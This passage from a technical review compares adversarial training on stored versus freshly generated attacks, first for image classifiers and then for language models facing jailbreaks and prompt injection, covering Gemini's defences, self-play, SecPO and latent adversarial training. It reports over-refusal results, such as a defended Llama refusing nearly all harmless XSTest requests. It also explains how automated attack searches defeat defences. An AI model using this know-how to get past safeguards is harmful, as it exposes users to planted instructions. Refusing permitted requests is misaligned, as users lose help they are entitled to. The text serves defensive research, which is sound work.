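Suppose there are 50 examples with 1,000 features each, s is 6, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker's budget is 4. Then φ is about 2.2. Both procedures fit the training data perfectly, but ordinary training gives a robust error of about 0.3%, while adversarial training with the attacker's budget gives about 18%.

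However, this example is not evidence for stored attacks. The worst attack is the same for every classifier with a positive weight on the first feature, so attacking an ordinary reference model and storing the results gives the same moved examples as adversarial training. Ordinary training on them produces the same classifier. Adding the original examples does not change the solution, because they lie farther from the boundary than their attacked copies. The two classes are more than 2ε apart, so the original data and the moved data are both least favourable pairs. Dohmatob's theorem does not distinguish between them, although one gives a robust error about 60 times as high as the other.

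Clarysse and colleagues looked for the same effect in images. They used what they call directed attacks, which people can see and which remove information about the object itself:

- In photographs of water birds and land birds, the attacker makes the bird darker or brighter without changing the background.
- In the same photographs, the attacker blurs the bird as if it were moving.
- In CIFAR-10 images, the attacker covers a square of 2 by 2 pixels in black.

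In the lighting experiment, adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training with fewer than about 200 training images, and a lower one with more. With motion blur, it hurt with 20 images but helped with 50. With black squares, it also hurt in small samples and helped in large ones. The attack search covered all positions of the square, all levels of blur and a fine grid of lighting levels, so these results don't depend on a weak attack, unlike many earlier ones.

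In the bird experiments, adversarial training made networks a little less likely to change their answer under attack. But it also made them wrong more often on unaltered images, and with few training examples this second effect was larger than the first. Searching more thoroughly for attacks during training made the results worse, though it usually doesn't. Stopping training early, a standard protection against overfitting, did not remove the effect.

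These findings are a good reason to compare adversarial training with ordinary training when data are scarce and the attack hides part of the object. They do not necessarily apply to the more usual attacks, which make tiny changes across all pixels. Clarysse and colleagues themselves describe adversarial training as one of the most effective defences against such attacks.

Adversarial training can go on for too long with larger datasets too. In robust overfitting, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while robust accuracy on new images gets worse. Goodfellow and colleagues already used the error on attacked validation images to decide when to stop training, because the error on unaltered ones had become almost flat. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network was less than half as accurate on attacked test images as on attacked training images.

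Robust networks are often less accurate on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 architecture that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. On ImageNet, adversarial training lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points for Kurakin and colleagues, but their network was not robust to iterative attacks. On MNIST, training on attacked images improved accuracy on unaltered images in the early experiments. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks act as a regulariser, keeping the network from fitting details of the training set. This helps a network that would otherwise overfit, but harms one that already has trouble fitting the data.

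### When someone else has altered the training data

Ordinary training has a weakness of its own if the engineer can't trust the dataset. Suppose that an outsider moves every training example by at most ε before the engineer receives it. Each original example then lies within ε of the example that the engineer has, so for any model

ordinary loss on the original data ≤ attacked loss on the altered data

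Adversarial training on the altered data lowers the right-hand side, which limits the loss on data the engineer has never seen. Ordinary training lowers only the loss on the altered examples and does not guarantee such a limit.

In the two-feature example, suppose the outsider supplies the dataset of stored full-strength attacks, in which the first class has means of 0.6 and −0.1. Ordinary training on it produces a classifier that is wrong on 57.6% of unaltered inputs. Adversarial training on the same data, with a budget of 0.4, gives the second feature no weight, because its mean is smaller in magnitude than the budget. The first feature keeps a positive weight. The resulting classifier is the optimal robust one, and it is wrong on 15.9% of unaltered inputs.

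The inequality does not guarantee robustness in general. To also limit the attacked loss on the original data, the engineer would have to train with a budget of 2ε, because the outsider has already moved each example by up to ε and the later attacker can move it by up to another ε. The classes may no longer be distinguishable at that budget.

### Adversarial training combined with more data

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% robust accuracy in 2017, and Frank cited 71% for a leading method in 2024. The attacks differed, so the gap is only a rough measure of progress. At the end of 2025, *Defense That Attacks* still described adversarial training as the most reliable defence.

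Several groups have tried to improve adversarial training by also changing the data. Clarysse and colleagues list methods that blend training images with one another, and others that use large collections of unlabelled images. In robust self-training, for example, a model first labels the unlabelled images, and the engineer then trains a network adversarially on both these and the original images. The additional images are ordinary data augmentation, prepared once before training, but the engineer still computes the attacks on the current model.

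## Language models: fixed sets of adversarial prompts or attacks generated during training

Developers of language models also have to choose between stored and fresh attacks. They fine-tune a model, or train it further, to refuse harmful requests. Attackers respond with jailbreaks, which disguise such requests so that the model complies. A model that reads emails or web pages for its user also faces prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in that material. Developers can collect attacks once, pair each with a good answer and fine-tune the model on the collection, or they can generate new attacks on the model as it trains. The usual measure of the result is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker gets the model to do what it should not.

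### A stored collection of attacks

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind built a stored collection for its Gemini 2.5 model:

1. Engineers created simulated conversations in which the model uses tools, such as email retrieval, and has access to private data.
2. They ran automated attack methods to produce thousands of planted texts that made the model follow the attacker's commands.
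3. They obtained a safe answer to each attack by adding a warning to the prompt and running the model again. They discarded any answer that a separate model judged to have followed the planted commands.

Google DeepMind then fine-tuned the model on the attacked conversations and their safe answers. This is fixed augmentation, although the company calls it adversarial training. It also used reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's own answers when they score well, so the results don't come from the stored answers alone.

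The table gives success rates for new attacks computed directly on each model. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

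The six rates fell by 47 percentage points on average, but the fine-tuning may not explain the whole drop, because Gemini 2.5 is a more capable model than 2.0. The engineers also used the same three methods to build the training data, so the results don't show how well the model resists other methods.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini* also reports an earlier test using 1,799 stored prompts with attacks optimised on Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The paper acknowledges that this result alone would have made Gemini 2.5 look more robust than it is. Stored attacks are an unreliable test here, as they were for image networks.

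Adding a warning to the prompt lowered the highest rate in the table, 94.6% for the calendar tool, to 6.2%. With the same warning, Gemini 2.0 without the fine-tuning had a rate of 10.8%. In this scenario, a few sentences in the prompt lowered the rate much more than the training did, although the warning can also stop the model from sharing data when the user wants it to.

### Attacks generated while the model trains

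Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train one model to play both attacker and defender. Each round works as follows:

1. The model receives a simple request, which is harmful in half of the cases and harmless in the other half.
2. As attacker, it rewrites the request, disguising a harmful one or making a harmless one look suspicious.
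3. As defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
4. A separate classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.
5. The defender earns a reward for harmless answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite, plus a reward for preserving the intent of the original request.
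6. Reinforcement learning updates the shared weights, and the next attacks come from the updated model.

Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues compared this procedure with reinforcement learning on stored attacks, starting both from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Both procedures greatly lowered the quality of ordinary conversation when used alone, so the table shows the versions that also included fine-tuning on general conversations.

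| Measure | Original model | Stored attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Attack success, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Attack success, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| False refusals, suspicious-looking requests | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| False refusals, XSTest | 4.4% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
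| Conversation quality (win rate against GPT-4o) | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

Self-play did better on three of the four attack collections and equally well on the fourth, but produced a few more false refusals. The model trained on stored attacks soon defended almost perfectly against its training attacks, which Liu and colleagues interpret as overfitting.

Self-play took only 44% to 48% longer than training on stored attacks, whereas seven-step attacks on images multiply the computation needed for training by eight. The self-play attacker generates each attack in one attempt and improves during training, so it doesn't need a separate search for each example. But the extra time goes into about 50% more training samples, and some of the improvement may come from those samples rather than from using new attacks.

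The four attack collections also consist of prompts written in advance. Liu and colleagues tested three adaptive methods, but report results only for the original and self-play models. On the 14B model, self-play lowered the three methods' success rates from 76% to 66%, from 21.8% to 10.8% and from 17.0% to 10.5%. The experiment therefore supports generating fresh attacks during training to prepare a model for unfamiliar prewritten prompts, but does not establish how much this helps against an attacker who adapts.

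Developers can also use both procedures in sequence. *MAGIC* (2026) first fine-tunes on a stored collection, then, during reinforcement learning, has a separate attacker model rewrite 30,000 requests, half of them harmful.

OpenAI also generates attacks during training. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used such attacks to train GPT-5-Mini to prioritise instructions from trusted sources over others. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar process for a browser agent, a model that clicks and types on web pages for its user. OpenAI trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning, has it test attacks on a simulated copy of the agent, and then retrains the agent, prioritising attacks that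 currently succeed. The account doesn't report success rates, false refusals or training costs. Neither source compares attacks generated during training with a fixed set.

### Fresh attacks on one model, stored for another

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on adaptive attackers in *SecPO*. They used 19,157 examples to train models to ignore planted instructions. In the baseline, Meta-SecAlign, every planted instruction follows a fixed template. In their adversarial training, a commercial language model generates new wordings for each instruction, the model being trained responds, and another model scores how far the response obeys the instruction. After 240 attempts, the wording with the highest score goes into the training batch.

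They also changed the loss. The baseline's loss trains the model to prefer a safe answer to an unsafe one while keeping it close to the original model's behaviour on the attacked prompt. But the original model tends to obey the attacker on that prompt, so staying close to it limits the defence. The new loss, SecPO, instead keeps the model close to the original model's behaviour on the same prompt without the attack.

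Chen and colleagues ran the fresh attacks only on Llama-3.1-8B, then reused them as a stored dataset for the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The table gives success rates for three adaptive methods that they did not use in training. The two search methods had up to 800 attempts per case, and the trained attacker had 10.

| Model | Attacks in training | Loss | Genetic search | Tree search | Trained attacker |
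|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Fixed templates | Baseline | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama | Fresh | Baseline | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Llama | Fresh | SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen | Fixed templates | Baseline | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen | Stored, from Llama | Baseline | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen | Stored, from Llama | SecPO | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

On a test with fixed wordings, attacks succeeded against the template-trained Llama only 1.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the Llama trained on fresh attacks with the same loss. A developer who ran only that test would have chosen the template-trained model, which is much weaker.

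The Qwen results are the strongest evidence for fixed augmentation in these experiments. The training computed no attacks on Qwen, yet with the SecPO loss the model withstood adaptive attacks about as well as Llama did. In a separate experiment with another training method, Chen and colleagues changed only the planted instructions in the dataset, replacing the original ones with the saved attacks. This lowered the success rate of genetic search on Qwen from 86.7% to 34.4%. Stored attacks can therefore be very useful if they are strong enough.

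These stored attacks, however, came from an adversarial training run rather than a single reference model, and each batch targeted the version of Llama at that point in the run. The run had about 75 updates of 256 examples each, and the search rarely found an effective attack after the 30th update. About 60% of the stored attacks therefore come from a period when most attacks failed. Either those failed attacks are useful training data for another model, or the first 40% produced most of the benefit.

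Chen and colleagues did not train the same model on both stored and fresh versions of these strong attacks. With the baseline loss, training Llama on fresh attacks reduced the success of the two search methods by a larger factor than training Qwen on stored attacks did, but the opposite was true for the trained attacker. The two models differ in too many ways for these results to establish which procedure is better.

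The saving in computation is clearer. The Llama run took 18 hours on 16 processors, or 288 processor-hours, plus millions of calls to commercial models. Training Qwen on the stored attacks took 56 processor-hours, although it has more than three times as many parameters. Both models stayed within about one percentage point of their original average performance on six general benchmarks. The defended Qwen succeeded 71.7% of the time on 60 tasks that required acting on retrieved information, the same as the original, so there was no sign it had learned to ignore retrieved material altogether.

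### Fresh answers to stored attacks

The stored answer to a prompt is a whole text, so it can become a poor training target if the model would now phrase a good answer differently, whereas an image's label stays correct however the classifier changes.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of producing the training answers for a fixed set of attacks. The set contains 100 harmful requests, each with stored jailbreak versions. In the baseline, the original model answers each plain request once, usually with a refusal, and the developer fine-tunes the model to give the same answer to the jailbreak versions. In the proposed method, the current model answers the jailbreak at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, given only the plain request, computes how likely it would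 have been to write each word of that answer. Training then moves the current model towards those probabilities.

Han and colleagues tested each defended model by training a separate attacker against it. With fresh answers, the models resisted about 99% of attacks on harmful requests that were not in the training set. The result for fixed answers is unclear, because the abstract gives 87% as the share of attacks that failed, while the introduction gives it as the share that succeeded. Fixed answers also damaged the models' other abilities more, and in one case the score on a mathematics benchmark fell by 28 percentage points.

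The method computes no attacks during training, but the model keeps producing new answers, so the method differs from ordinary training on a fixed dataset. If the result holds up, fixed sets of adversarial prompts are weak partly because of the answers stored with them, and developers could correct that part without searching for new attacks.

### Perturbing the model's internal representations

Searching for attacks in text is expensive because words are discrete, so an attacker cannot follow a gradient in small steps as with pixels. Inside the model, however, text becomes lists of numbers, called activations, which can change gradually. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) uses this to attack the activations directly. With model parameters θ and a perturbation δ of the activations, the aim is

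min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of L(safe answer) − L(harmful answer) ]

where L is the loss on an answer. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives one concrete recipe:

1. Run the model on a harmful request and take its activations at the input and at layers 8, 16 and 24.
2. Use 16 gradient steps to find a perturbation of length less than 6.0 that makes the harmful answer more likely and the safe answer less likely.
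3. With the perturbation in place, update the weights to reverse this effect, taking four gradient steps per round.

Training lasts 500 steps, and the attack perturbs only the prompt's activations. This method is the closest of the language-model methods here to adversarial training on images, because it uses a gradient attack with a fixed budget.

Liu and colleagues compared models trained this way with models trained by their own method, self-play. The first group almost never gave harmful answers, but the share of harmless XSTest requests they answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 94.8% to 55.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. After self-play, the shares were 94.8% and 96.4%. The first group's Llama model refused too many harmless requests to be useful in practice, though other settings might give a better balance.

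Chen and colleagues tried a related method that perturbs ten added vectors at the model's input. Attacks with fixed wordings succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on templates. In one setting, the score on a knowledge benchmark fell from 46.5% to 25.9%, which is a good reason to reject that setting. They report only fixed-wording attacks for these models, and the weak template-trained model also looked safe on that test, so the success rates do not show how well the models would resist an adaptive attacker.

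### Why the distance formulas do not carry over

The transport formula uses a distance between inputs, and there is no agreed distance for prompts. Counting changed words is a poor measure, because deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while replacing every word can leave it unchanged. In principle, it would be enough to know which pairs of inputs an attacker can turn into the same text, but for prompt injection that may be every pair.

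Suppose an attacker can add any text before or after an email. If one email reads "The meeting is at three" and another reads "The meeting is at four", the attacker can add the second sentence after the first email, or the first sentence before the second email, and both then contain the same text. A model asked for the time in the original email can't be right in both cases. The attacker can do this with any two emails, so for two equally likely classes of email that need different answers, D is 0 and the robust Bayes error is 50%. If we count only harmful outputs as errors, a model that refuses everything has a robust error of 0. A developer can't use either number to choose a training procedure.

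The two emails also show that no model can fully meet the goal behind the SecPO loss, which is to respond to every attacked prompt as the original model would without the attack. Chen and colleagues accept that a model meeting this goal may not exist, and they aim only to approximate one on the training examples.

Language models have no natural attack budget either. The limit of 6.0 in latent adversarial training applies to activations and doesn't bind an attacker who writes text. OpenAI describes the places where its agent may encounter planted instructions as an "effectively unbounded surface area". Researchers therefore usually limit the number of attempts instead. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 1% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts and a 55% chance within 800. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so a success rate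 means little without the number of attempts and the method. A defence can also make attacks more expensive. In tests on tasks with tools, successful attacks on Chen and colleagues' defended Qwen cost $34.90 on average, compared with $5.92 for the template-trained version.

A language model can give many different good answers, and someone has to judge them, whereas the multiclass formulas require each output to be one of a fixed list of labels. Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 outputs by hand and found that one benchmark's official rule, which looks for a particular word in the answer, had wrongly counted 67 as successful attacks. Their own rule, which required nine unanimous votes from three language models, made no mistakes on the same outputs.

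Liu and colleagues prove a theorem that requires no distances or labels. It assumes a reward model that scores every answer from −1 to 1, with negative scores for unsafe answers and 0 for a plain refusal. If the attacker and defender reach an equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing strategy alone, then every answer the defender gives is safe. The defender could always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to that prompt and push the average below 0, so no such prompt exists.

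This guarantee applies to the solution of the game, which training may not reach, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It also depends on what the reward model scores as safe. A defender that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem, because it scores 0 on every prompt. If the attacker sends only requests for which refusal is the best answer, the two are in equilibrium, and the game gives the defender no incentive to become more helpful. As with the least favourable pair, the equilibrium does little to determine how the model should behave on inputs that the attacker does not use. Liu and colleagues address this outside the theorem, by including harmless requests in training.
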